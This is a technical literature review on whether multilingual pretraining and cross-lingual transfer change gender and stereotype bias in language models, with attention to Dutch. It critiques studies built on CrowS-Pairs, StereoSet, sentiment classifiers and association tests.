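Here $x_w$ is the vector for the word and $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of the contrast. The group subtracted from this the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. For example, if an English-only and a bilingual model differed by 2.42 and two English-only models typically differed by 2.26, the reported difference would be 0.16.

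Models that work identically can store the same information along different axes, so the group aligned each pair of models before comparing them. They used 3,000 common English words, none of them test words, to find the rotation that best matched one model's vectors to the other's. They present the differences that remain after alignment as a main finding. But their measure compares relations inside each model, and a rotation can't change those because it turns the word and the contrast together and leaves the projection the same. That is why they got exactly the same average, 0.386, whichever layer they used to fit the rotation. The alignment therefore adds no support for the result.

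All four medians are above zero, and the group reports the same for each of the eight languages. The differences are small relative to the baseline. Two English-only models disagreed by 2.26 after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, so a second language added between 7 and 17%. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of seeds for each length of training. When the amount of English is held equal, the median difference is about as large as the standard deviation among the seed comparisons (0.18). The eight languages share this baseline, so if it is too low, all eight results are too high. Each bilingual model had only one seed.

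The difference was larger when total training was equal, and the bilingual models had seen half as much English. This is only weak evidence that losing English text matters more than gaining another language, because the bilingual models in the other comparison had trained for twice as long as the English-only ones, which could also have changed their vectors.

### What this says about gender and Dutch

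Only one of the 50 contrasts, mother and father, concerns gender directly. The test words cover ten topics, including food, religion, law and clothing, but not jobs. The main results average over all 50 contrasts and ignore the direction of each change, so a model that moved "nurse" towards "mother" would get the same number as one that moved it equally far towards "father".

The changes don't seem to be especially cultural either. As a control, the group tested 100 common physical words, such as names of body parts. These shifted by 0.483 on average, more than the 0.386 for the main list. The second language apparently changed the model's representation of English in general, so a shift in "wedding dress" doesn't necessarily come from how Dutch or Chinese writers describe weddings.

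The main experiment also measures how another language affects English representations, whereas a Dutch researcher wants to know how English affects Dutch ones. Mukherjee and colleagues did make a smaller comparison in that direction, between models trained only on one of the other languages and their bilingual counterparts. However, the baseline comes from English-only models. Without several Dutch-only models trained with different seeds, nobody can tell whether English changed the Dutch representations by more than chance would. The Dutch test words were also machine translations, and 351 of the 1,000 needed a manual check.

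The experiment still makes it plausible that English could change a model's Dutch associations, since languages that share parameters affect one another even when the amount of text is held equal. A bias test would be needed to show whether that change makes the Dutch associations more or less stereotyped.

### Dutch models that nobody has tested for bias

The training text for these experiments came from BabyBabelLM, a collection that Jumelet and colleagues built for 45 languages. It combines speech to children, schoolbooks, children's books and subtitles suitable for children, and is meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. Dutch and eight other languages each have the equivalent of about 100 million English words, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. These nine datasets are therefore comparable in size, but their register differs because the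 mix of sources varies. Where there was too little material, Jumelet and colleagues filled the gap mainly with more film and television subtitles. Many Dutch subtitles are translations from English, so even the Dutch-only models may have learned from some American scripts.

Mukherjee and colleagues searched the text they used for documents that mixed English with another language and found only 2,721 among about 3.1 million non-English documents. This kind of check detects English sentences but not sentences translated from English.

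Jumelet and colleagues trained a Dutch-only model and a Dutch–English model, each with the GPT-2 architecture and about 17 million parameters. The Dutch-only model went through its corpus ten times, and the bilingual model went through both corpora five times. Total training was therefore about equal, but the bilingual model trained on the same Dutch text half as often. Adding English raised accuracy in Dutch topic classification by 24.8 points and left grammar scores largely unchanged in most languages.

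The evaluation of the Dutch-only and bilingual models covers grammar, knowledge and reasoning, but not bias. Running Dutch minimal pairs through both models would be the easiest available way to test how adding English to the pretraining data affects gender bias in Dutch. The models are small, so it is easy to train more seeds. A large gain on one task shows that the two models can differ in their Dutch abilities, so a higher stereotype score would be hard to interpret without a language modelling score.

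### The share of English

English made up 20% of the pretraining data for Nie's multilingual model and about 50% for the other two groups' bilingual models. Experiments with equal shares of each language can't show what happens when English outweighs Dutch by several hundred to one, as it does in Llama 2's pretraining data.

To test that, a research group could keep the Dutch text at, say, 1 billion tokens and add 0, 1, 9 or 99 billion tokens of English, so that English makes up 0, 50, 90 or 99% of the total. Adding English also lengthens training, so the group would need comparison models in which German or French replaces the English. A change in the Dutch gender scores would point to English only if the other language had a different effect. If 99 billion tokens of French changed the scores as much as 99 billion tokens of English did, the cause would be the longer training or multilingual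 text in general.

No published study seems to have trained models from scratch in this way and measured their gender bias. An early experiment with word vectors tested a similar idea without changing any training text. To use vectors from several languages together, researchers have to align them in one shared space, and they can choose which language's space to use. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) reports that this choice changed the gender bias of a system that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Aligning the vectors to a language with rich grammatical gender reduced the bias, as did aligning them to English vectors already treated to remove gender bias.

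The closest comparison for a large language model concerns Basque, which has no grammatical gender. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compares the occupations recommended by Llama 2 and Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque. The researchers expected Latxa to be less influenced by gender, but when the United States was the host country, Llama 2's recommendations were up to four times closer to an even gender distribution. The model trained on more Basque and a smaller share of English was therefore more biased in this case. However, Latxa had learned from all of Llama 2's English before it was trained on Basque, and it was prompted only in English, so the result is little evidence of how biased Latxa is in Basque.

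## Experiments on cross-lingual transfer in sentiment analysis

Companies use sentiment classifiers to sort reviews and complaints by how positive they are. To build one, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on rated texts, such as product reviews with one to five stars. These are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages, so a developer with too few Dutch reviews can fine-tune a multilingual model on English ones and then apply it to Dutch. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, which means applying what a model learned from text or labelled examples in one language to another language.

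A sentiment classifier trained on English reviews and applied to another language could pick up foreign bias from those reviews or from the other languages in its pretraining text. In 2023 two research groups tried to separate these sources, but neither included Dutch.

### Changing only the person

A counterfactual test gives the classifier two sentences that differ only in the person, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". The two should get the same rating. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, average the difference over $N$ pairs:

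$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(s_i\mid\text{man})-R(s_i\mid\text{woman})\big]$$

$R$ is the rating, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). A sentence that gets a 4 with "him" and a 1 with "her" adds 3 to the sum. A positive average means that the classifier rates sentences about women lower than sentences about men, and a negative average means the reverse. The pairs for origin contrast a minority with the majority.

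The score compares ratings, not the probabilities of "he" and "she", so the greater frequency of "he" doesn't affect it directly. It measures unequal treatment in a task rather than stereotyped association.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use 3% of the rating scale, or 0.12 points, as a reference. A classifier reaches this average if it takes one point off 12 of every 100 sentences about women, or if it drops three of every 100 from 5 to 1. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), the related study that produced the test sentences, calls the 3% band arbitrary and warns that a bias inside it may still be unacceptable.

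As with the stereotype score, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Both studies therefore also tabulate which ratings changed into which.

The test sentences extend an English set from 2018 to German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers helped rewrite the templates to sound natural and follow each language's grammar. Each language has between 2,880 and 4,928 gender pairs. The pairs for origin are less closely matched. To test bias against Turks in German, for example, the set contrasts "dem Türken" (the Turk) with "ihm" (him), because writers rarely mention that someone belongs to the majority. A difference in rating could partly come from swapping a noun for a pronoun.

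### Three systems for each language

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built three kinds of classifier for each of the five languages. The multilingual ones start from mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages.

| System | Pretraining | Rated reviews for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Mixed | many languages | 200,000 in the target language |
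| Transfer | many languages | about 2.2 million in English |

A developer would normally choose between the monolingual and transfer systems. The mixed system is included to help explain any difference between them. It uses the same rated reviews as the monolingual system, so a difference between those two points to pretraining. A difference between the mixed and transfer systems points to the English reviews, because both systems use the same pretrained model.

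In early trials, bias varied substantially with the random seed even when accuracy on reviews was stable. The group therefore fine-tuned each system five times and used the majority rating from the five copies.

### More bias in five of nine comparisons

The transfer systems were as biased as the monolingual ones or more so. There were no tests of origin in Chinese.

| Language | Gender: transfer against monolingual | Main source of the change | Origin: transfer against monolingual |
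|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | more biased | pretraining | about the same |
| English | more biased | pretraining | about the same |
| Chinese | more biased | English reviews | – |
| German | about the same | pretraining | more biased |
| Spanish | about the same | pretraining | more biased |

The paper shows the size of the averages only in a chart. The chart's gender axis runs from −0.25 to 0.15, so the largest average gender gap is at most a quarter of a point, about twice the reference band. The origin axis goes up to 0.6, five times the band. The largest jump for origin was in German, where the mixed system often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible rating. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not find the reason.

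In Japanese, the monolingual system had almost no gender bias, while both multilingual systems were biased against men. The transfer system's bias came from giving too many sentences about women the top rating. A bias against men is less surprising in this task than in a test of job titles. *Bias Beyond English* suggests that models may associate men with violence and aggression. The rated reviews could also contribute if, for instance, people who mention a wife or daughter are often writing about a gift she liked.

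The Chinese result shows why average bias isn't enough to compare the two systems. The paper counts the transfer system as more biased, but its closer analysis describes that system's average bias as similar in size to the monolingual system's and opposite in direction. The kind of error changed more than the average size did. When the monolingual system rated a man and a woman differently, the gap was usually one point, while the transfer system frequently jumped between very positive and very negative.

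German and Spanish show a similar change, even though their average gender gaps were "about the same". The transfer system's average gap was slightly smaller, but its confidence interval was much wider. Both systems rated the same pairs, so the wider interval means that the ratings within pairs differed more. Every such difference is an error in this test, so the transfer system treated men and women less consistently, even though its errors largely cancelled out in the average.

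Replacing English BERT, which was pretrained only on English, with mBERT increased gender bias in English. This result is hard to explain if the added bias comes from English text. Either the other languages contributed bias or something else about the multilingual model did. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues allow for both, and write that some artefact of multilingual training could be responsible.

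The researchers also tested distilled systems, which are smaller and trained to imitate larger models, because developers often use these to save computing power. Distillation tended to reduce gender bias in monolingual systems, but it significantly increased gender bias in the transfer systems for German, Spanish and Chinese. The paper's general advice to consider compressed models is therefore poor for developers who rely on transfer and are worried about gender bias.

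### Does grammatical gender explain the pattern?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the effect on gender bias to depend on grammar. In Spanish, a tired man is "cansado" and a tired woman "cansada", so a model has to track gender to predict the ending. Earlier research suggests that such agreement puts more gender information into a model's vectors, and that more gender information is associated with more gender bias. Since the languages in a multilingual model share parameters, pretraining on languages like Spanish could add gender information to the model's English, Chinese and Japanese, while languages without agreement could dilute it in Spanish and German. They therefore expected gender bias to rise in English, Chinese and Japanese and fall in Spanish and German.

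They conclude that the hypothesis holds in all five languages, which seems too generous. It does fit Japanese and English, where bias rose mainly because of pretraining. In Chinese the main cause was the English reviews, which the hypothesis isn't about. The drop in German and Spanish is so small that the same paper describes the bias there as unchanged. That leaves two clear cases, both increases, and the same increases would appear if multilingual pretraining raised gender bias regardless of grammar. A clear drop in a language like Spanish would be much better evidence.

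Results for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, offer weak outside support for the hypothesis. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) reports that Turkish-only models looked less biased overall than multilingual ones, but it used an association test on sentence vectors, a kind of test that is unreliable for BERT-type models.

The hypothesis makes no firm prediction for Dutch, which marks gender more than English but less than German. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by pretraining one model on Dutch and Spanish and another on Dutch and Chinese, with equal amounts of text, and comparing the models' gender bias in Dutch.

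### What else changed with the languages

Every comparison is within one language and uses the same sentences, and the monolingual and mixed systems learned from the same rated reviews. But the pretrained models were off the shelf, so they differ in more than their languages. They were trained on different corpora, and the monolingual models have vocabularies of 30,000 to 32,000 tokens and 110 million parameters, against 120,000 tokens and 179 million parameters for mBERT. The difference in parameters matters less than it seems to, because the networks are about the same size apart from their vocabularies. mBERT's roughly 89,000 extra tokens each need a vector of 768 numbers, which accounts for 68 of the 69 million extra parameters.

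A more worrying difference is that the group fine-tuned the multilingual models with a learning rate 100 times larger than the one it used for the monolingual models. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it could affect how erratically a classifier rates unfamiliar sentences. This comparison is supposed to isolate the effect of pretraining, but the models also differ in learning rate. Fine-tuning the monolingual models at several learning rates would show whether this matters.

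The comparison meant to isolate the effect of the English reviews has a similar problem, since the transfer system was trained on about eleven times as many reviews as the mixed one. English is a useful control because the mixed and transfer systems were both trained on English reviews and differ only in the number and source of those reviews. Pretraining affected gender bias in English more than the reviews did, so the number of reviews was probably not decisive there.

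The transfer system may also have been worse at the task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only for English reviews (0.69), so its accuracy on Japanese or German reviews is unknown. Although poor performance can make a model look unbiased on CrowS-Pairs, it can make a sentiment classifier look more biased. A classifier that has not learned to rely on words like "irritating" may react to "her" or "Turk" instead.

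The four-language study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the monolingual systems with simple classifiers that had no pretraining and whose only input was which words a review contained. The simple classifiers had F1 scores of 0.38 to 0.53, against 0.56 to 0.65 for the pretrained systems, and were the most biased in every language, for both gender and origin. Weaker performance therefore went with more bias, the reverse of the usual result on association tests, though the two kinds of classifier also differ in design.

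The increase in sentiment bias doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower CrowS-Pairs scores that Nie and colleagues found after multilingual pretraining, because a multilingual model that is worse at German could produce both results. Goldfarb-Tarrant's later thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), found that the most common measure of bias in pretrained models did not predict bias in the tasks built on them, which is another reason not to expect the two kinds of test to agree.

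Chance is also hard to rule out. The confidence intervals cover variation between sentence pairs, not between seeds. The pairs reuse the same templates and emotion words, so thousands of them contain less information than thousands of independent pairs would. Five rounds of fine-tuning also don't measure how the result would change with another pretraining seed.

### Varying each stage with the same five languages

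Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, avoided one of these problems by pretraining some of the models themselves. They studied Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish, and ran a separate experiment for each training stage.

For the fine-tuning comparison, they fine-tuned the published mBERT on rated texts in either one language or all five. For the pretraining comparison, they trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia in either one language or all five, then fine-tuned each on a single language. They made two versions of the five-language model, one trained on the combined text of all five monolingual models and the other on only as much text in total as a single monolingual model. These versions cover both ways of matching a bilingual model with a monolingual one, by the amount of text per language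 or by the total. The published bias scores are not labeled by version.

Their classifiers choose between positive and negative, and the test uses the probability $p$ of "positive". For each template $S_j$, such as "Everyone hates … women", they fill in the groups $t_1$ to $t_m$ and take the standard deviation of the probabilities. They then average over the set $S$ of templates:

$$\text{variation}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S_j\in S}\operatorname{sd}\big(p(S_j^{t_1}),\dots,p(S_j^{t_m})\big)$$

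If a classifier gave three religions probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in one template (invented figures), the variation would be about 0.08. A classifier that ignored religion would score zero. The published scores, averaged here over the five languages and over sentences about women and men, look like this:

| Groups compared | Fine-tuned on one language | Fine-tuned on five | Pretrained on one language | Pretrained on five |
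|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Religion | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nationality | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on five languages increased the variation in 26 of 30 comparisons. The four exceptions all concerned race in English and Italian. Pretraining on five languages lowered the variation in 15 comparisons, raised it in 14 and left it unchanged in one. The direction partly depended on the language, as variation fell in five of six comparisons for English and rose in all six for Italian. Levy and colleagues conclude that multilingual fine-tuning usually amplifies bias and that multilingual pretraining has no consistent effect.

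Later papers have not always distinguished between the stages. In their introduction, Nie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that multilingual pretraining typically lowers bias. The study did not find this, though they describe its fine-tuning result correctly a page later. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) cites the study as showing that fine-tuning amplifies biases, but includes gender among them.

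The study provides no evidence on whether either training stage changes gender bias, because it compares the stages only for race, religion and nationality. Levy and colleagues tested gender separately in published multilingual models and found no significant difference between the ratings for men and women, but they used only 54 sentences and could easily have missed a difference. When the sentences also mentioned a race, religion or nationality, the ratings for men and women differed significantly in many languages.

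Even for the other groups, the language of the rated texts may not have caused the amplification. The English, Spanish and Chinese texts were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews, so fine-tuning on all five languages also mixed registers. When Levy and colleagues used only Amazon reviews in three languages, the changes in predicted probabilities were smaller.

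The measure can also produce amplification by itself. About two thirds of the rated texts were positive, and classifiers fine-tuned only on Chinese leaned heavily towards "positive". Groups have little room to differ near the top of the scale, because the same small push from a group's name moves a probability of 0.95 only about a fifth as far as one of 0.50. Fine-tuning on five languages made the Chinese predictions less positive, so the gaps between groups could have grown even if the associations behind them had not changed.

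Levy and colleagues also fine-tuned a single mBERT on all five languages and gave it the same sentences in each. For sentences about Italian women, the probability of "positive" was 0.118 above the average for all nationalities in Italian and 0.013 below it in English. The models generally favoured nationalities from countries where the test language is official. Although the languages shared parameters, the model's associations evidently still differed between them. The models also favoured Americans and Canadians in the four languages for which the study gives figures on them (all but Hebrew), and English text may be part of the reason.

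### Newer models

Both studies used BERT-type models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a large current model. A chatbot can rate a Dutch review without any fine-tuning on rated reviews, so researchers need not choose between Dutch and English reviews for fine-tuning. In the closest recent work, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave 4,900 matching prompts in English and Swahili to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For some kinds of bias, the share of stereotyped replies differed between the languages by up to 12 percentage points. Gemini's replies were neutral in tone twice as often in Swahili as in English. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, so its safety training apparently did not carry over fully to Swahili.

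These results show that the language of the prompt still matters, but they can't show which training stage is responsible, because outsiders cannot retrain either model on a different mix of languages. With an open multilingual model, researchers could fine-tune one copy on Dutch ratings and another on the same number of English ratings, then test both on the same Dutch sentence pairs.

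## Comparisons of published monolingual and multilingual models

To compare monolingual and multilingual models, researchers usually run the same bias test on models that others have already released, without pretraining new ones. This takes little compute and covers models that people use, including the main Dutch ones. But released models differ in more than language, so any difference in scores has several possible causes.

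### Dutch CrowS-Pairs

To make *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis translated the American sentence pairs with Google Translate, and two native speakers checked the results. They changed names, turned dollars into euros and replaced some of the groups. A pair about Americans' fear of African Americans, for example, became one about Dutch people's fear of Moroccans. They removed 45 pairs that were incoherent or irrelevant in the Netherlands, such as those about the Amish. Of the remaining 1,463 pairs, 262 are about gender.

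They also corrected faults in the original. One English pair contrasts "Women don't know how to drive" with "Men know how to drive", which changes both the group and the claim. The Dutch version, "Vrouwen kunnen niet autorijden" and "Mannen kunnen niet autorijden" ("Women/Men can't drive"), changes only the group.

Strazda and Spanakis then used the original CrowS-Pairs formula to score three masked models. (They tested GEITje and Mistral with prompts instead.)

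| Model | Pretraining text | Stereotype score, all pairs | Stereotype score, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | Dutch, 12 GB | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| RobBERT | Dutch web text, 39 GB | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in 104 languages | 52.4 | 52.3 |

In whole numbers, RobBERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in 140 of the 262 gender pairs, mBERT in 137 and BERTje in 135. For a model with no preference, the standard error of the gender score is

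$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{262}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. RobBERT has the highest score, and even that is only 1.1 standard errors above 50. So none of the three models shows a gender bias that chance couldn't easily produce.

The results don't distinguish the models from each other either. All three scored the same sentences, so comparing them depends on how they split the pairs on which they disagree. RobBERT prefers the stereotype in five more pairs than BERTje. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if they agreed on the other 257 pairs. Even then, if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the same model one time in 16. If the models disagree on more pairs, as they surely do, the evidence is weaker still. With disagreement on 30% of pairs, a three-point difference would need about 1,300 gender pairs to reach significance, five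 times as many as the Dutch set contains.

These scores don't show that the Dutch models are free of gender stereotypes. RobBERT's developers found that its ranking of "hij" ("he") and "zij" ("she") followed the perceived gender of a job. Any translated pairs that contrast "zij" with "hij" would also understate stereotypes about women, because "zij" can also mean "they".

The overall scores are more precise, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Both Dutch-only models score clearly above 50, while mBERT's 52.4 is just inside the range expected by chance. Each Dutch model chose the stereotyped sentence in 35 more pairs than mBERT did, a difference that would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 320 of the 1,463 pairs. Gender accounts for almost none of this difference, since RobBERT chose three more stereotyped gender sentences than mBERT and BERTje chose two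 fewer. RobBERT's higher score comes mainly from pairs about social class (103 against 77 of 171) and disability (47 against 31 of 58), while mBERT chose more of the stereotyped sentences about race.

Strazda and Spanakis attribute the pattern to the training text, arguing that large, varied web collections expose a model to more stereotypes than the Wikipedia text used to train mBERT. The amount of text does not explain the pattern well, because RobBERT was trained on more than three times as much as BERTje and got the same overall score. The use of Wikipedia is a plausible explanation, but it would apply equally to a model trained only on Dutch Wikipedia. Adding such a model to the comparison would help to separate the effect of the text's source from that of multilingual training. So would testing XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that, like RobBERT, was trained on web pages.

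### Scores from different language versions

Strazda and Spanakis also tested English models on the English pairs and French models on the French ones. On gender, English BERT scored 60.2 and RoBERTa 57.5, while the French models CamemBERT and FlauBERT scored 59.0 and 48.3. They conclude that, with all categories combined, English models show the most bias and Dutch models the least.

The gender results give little support to this ranking of languages. English BERT scored 6.8 points higher than RobBERT, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.3 points, because the two gender sets are similar in size. The two French models differed by 10.7 points on the same test, so the choice of model within a language can matter more than the language. Model size may also have affected the scores, since RoBERTa was the large version and the Dutch models were base versions.

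The tests also differ. Pairs that lose their stereotype in translation pull a score towards 50. If a fifth of the pairs were affected, a model that would have scored 60.2 would score 58.2. Two thirds would have to be affected to lower the score to RobBERT's 53.4, which seems too many for a set that native speakers checked. Translation losses could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

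The largest translation project shows most clearly how much the versions can differ. In *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary*, Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024) translated the pairs by hand into Arabic, Catalan, German, Argentine Spanish, Italian, Maltese and Chinese, producing 11,139 new pairs. "Women don't know how to drive" worked everywhere, but a sentence about the Ku Klux Klan worked only in the United States. "Mexicans love to cook tacos" became a sentence about Turks and döner in German, Japanese people and sushi in Chinese, and Black people and stew in Argentine Spanish, while the Italian and Catalan translators kept the Mexicans. A German and an Argentine model that "fail" this item therefore show different associations, one about a nationality and the other about skin colour.

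Grammar also makes it harder to create French pairs that differ in only one word. Fort and colleagues checked the English and French sets for pairs that differed in more than one word. They found 275 in English and could fix all but three. They found 252 in French but could not fix 75 of them because of grammar, such as adjective endings that change with gender.

Running one multilingual model on every language version doesn't make the scores comparable across languages. mBERT's overall scores in the seven new languages range from 48.4 in Chinese to 55.5 in Spanish, but this range reflects both differences between the tests and differences in how well mBERT handles each language. Comparisons are safer within one language version, where at least the sentences are the same.

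### mBERT scores lower, XLM-RoBERTa does not

Fort and colleagues made such comparisons in all seven languages. In this table, the monolingual column averages one to three models per language.

| Language | Monolingual, average | Monolingual, range | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7 | 49.5–56.2 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| Catalan | 53.5 | 52.2–55.9 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| German | 54.5 | 53.1–55.9 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
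| Spanish | 52.9 | one model | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | 49.0–58.0 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Maltese | 55.4 | one model | 52.5 | 48.1 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 53.8–57.9 | 48.4 | 61.7 |
| **Average** | **54.3** | | **52.0** | **54.1** |

Fort and colleagues observe that monolingual models often score higher than multilingual ones, with exceptions such as Spanish. In the table, this depends on the multilingual model. The monolingual average is higher than mBERT's score in six of the seven languages, but higher than XLM-RoBERTa's in only three. Across all seven languages, the monolingual models and XLM-RoBERTa score nearly the same.

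Both mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa cover about 100 languages, so if training on many languages lowered the stereotype score by itself, XLM-RoBERTa should score low too. The difference between them fits the Wikipedia explanation better, since XLM-RoBERTa was trained on Common Crawl. Two models are too few to prove this, because they also differ in vocabulary, training recipe and amount of text. But the result weakens the Dutch comparison, in which mBERT was the only multilingual masked model.

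Another possible cause is the type of model. Fort and colleagues, like Strazda and Spanakis, suspect that RoBERTa-type models score higher than BERT-type models, but the evidence is mixed. The German RoBERTa scored 2.8 points below the German BERT, and the two types tied in Dutch.

With about 1,400 to 1,700 pairs per language, the standard error of each score is roughly 1.2 to 1.3 points. The Spanish exception is therefore uncertain, because BETO, the only Spanish model, scores 2.6 points below mBERT. Scores also vary among the monolingual models, by nearly seven points in Arabic and nine in Italian. A researcher who tested only one Italian model could have reported that monolingual training raises bias by five points or lowers it by four, depending on the model.

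The published scores pool all nine kinds of bias, so they can't show whether gender follows the same pattern. It may not, because in the Dutch results the overall gap and the gender gap were barely related.

### The better language model is usually the more stereotyped one

Results on a translated version of StereoSet point in the same direction as those in the mBERT column. For *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, Öztürk and colleagues used Amazon's translation service to put the test into German, French, Spanish and Turkish. In half of the 4,229 items, a model fills a gap in a sentence, and in the other half it chooses the next sentence. The test also checks language skill with a language modelling score, on which a model that chose at random would get 50.

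They compared models of the same type (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), which removes one confound. The monolingual model had the higher stereotype score in 11 of 14 comparisons. These are the results for BERT:

| Language | Monolingual, language modelling | Monolingual, stereotype score | mBERT, language modelling | mBERT, stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.8 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 55.2 |
| German | 75.8 | 55.6 | 71.5 | 53.6 |
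| Turkish | 76.5 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 51.7 |
| French | 55.6 | 45.6 | 69.9 | 54.7 |
| Spanish | 59.0 | 52.7 | 68.5 | 54.8 |

In every row, the model with the better language modelling score also has the higher stereotype score. The French and Spanish BERT models seem to be exceptions to the pattern of monolingual models being more biased, but they are barely better than random choice at distinguishing meaningful from meaningless text. On the next-sentence items, the Spanish model does worse than chance.

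The five GPT-2 comparisons follow the same pattern, but the four T5 comparisons are less consistent. The German and French T5 models were slightly worse at language modelling than the multilingual one, yet still about two points more stereotyped. Skill at language modelling therefore looks like the main explanation for the differences in stereotyping in this study, though probably not the only one. The finding is compatible with the idea that a monolingual model learns more of everything, including stereotypes.

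The multilingual GPT-2's English score of 50.3 is near the unbiased score of 50, but this doesn't mean that the model was indifferent to stereotypes, because the score is an average of 55.1 on the gap-filling items and 45.6 on the next-sentence items. On the next-sentence items, the model leaned against the stereotype in all five languages. Öztürk and colleagues had to calculate the two halves differently, so part of this reversal may come from the scoring.

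Only 497 of the items concern gender, and the main results combine them with items on profession, race and religion. According to the study, machine translation into languages with grammatical gender can also produce sentences whose grammar favours one option, most noticeably in French.

### The Turkish exception

*Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* contradicts this pattern most directly. Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm compared four sizes and versions of BERTurk, a BERT model trained on Turkish, with two versions of mBERT and with mT5, the multilingual T5. They concluded that the Turkish-only models were less biased overall.

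Caglidil and colleagues translated into Turkish the association tests that pair men and women with career and family, or with science and art, and replaced the American names with Turkish ones. They also added tests of whether a model links female engineers with incompetence or hostility. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so the tests had to rely on names and on words such as "men" and "girls".

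Their conclusion rests mostly on which tests were statistically significant, and the pattern is erratic. In tests on single words, the Turkish-only models showed associations for first names, while the multilingual ones showed them for group words such as "men" and "girls". The BERTurk versions that ignore capital letters produced many more significant results than those that keep them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In one test of likability, the mBERT version that keeps capitals had an effect size above 1 with a mixed set of names and no significant effect with traditional Muslim names, while the version that ignores capitals showed the reverse.

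If capital letters or a new list of names can change the results this much, the tests can't support a conclusion about multilingual training. Caglidil and colleagues themselves question whether the method suits such models. Size is another confound among the Turkish models. On one test of competence, the effect was 0.74 in the smaller model and 1.05 in the larger one, which also had a vocabulary four times as big. The StereoSet result for Turkish doesn't settle the question, because the 0.8-point difference between Turkish BERT and mBERT is within the margin of error.

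### Flowers, insects and pleasant words

A low bias score is a good sign only if the model can represent associations at all. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, tested this with two associations unrelated to gender, people's general preference for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons. They reasoned that a model trained on human text should reproduce these preferences in any language. If multilingual training weakens them, a multilingual model's low score on a gender test may reflect a general loss of associations rather than a gain in fairness.

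Earlier studies had translated the American word lists, which causes small problems. In Spanish, "fiddle" and "violin" both become "violín", and "blade" becomes "hoja", which also means a sheet of paper. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño therefore asked native speakers to write their own lists of 25 flowers, insects, pleasant things and so on, using words common in their culture. They analysed 82 sets of lists in nine languages, including 24 each in German and Italian but none in Dutch.

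For part of the study, the researchers trained their own word vectors on 1.7 billion words of web text per language. They compared vectors trained on one language with vectors trained on the combined text of two languages or all nine. The combined data kept all the text from each language, so a weaker association in German, for example, could not be due to having less German text. With few exceptions, the multilingual vectors showed weaker associations, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible cause is that words in different languages can share a spelling. In a joint vocabulary without capital letters, English "gift" and German "Gift" (poison) share a single vector.

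The drop was much larger in released language models. Monolingual BERT models showed weaker associations than ordinary word vectors, and multilingual models showed even weaker ones. In some languages the effect was negative, with insects appearing more pleasant than flowers, which a model is unlikely to have learned from any corpus. The researchers fed in single words without a sentence and added up the vectors of each word's pieces, and they suspect that this step damages the meaning. Since multilingual tokenizers usually cut words into more pieces, the method itself could make multilingual models look less biased.

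The study also shows the risk of relying on one translated list, as the Turkish study and the first Dutch tests did. Five American speakers wrote English lists for the flower test, and in the monolingual web vectors, three of the five speakers' lists gave an effect that could have been zero. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño conclude that no single list can represent a language.

### Norwegian models and the labour market

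All the tests described so far treat equal scores for both groups as the ideal. *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) instead compares models with official statistics on who does which job. The study took 418 occupations from Norway's statistics bureau and had six masked models fill the gap in sentences such as "… er lege" ("… is a doctor"). Norwegian is closely related to Dutch and, like Dutch, has separate words for "she" ("hun") and "he" ("han").

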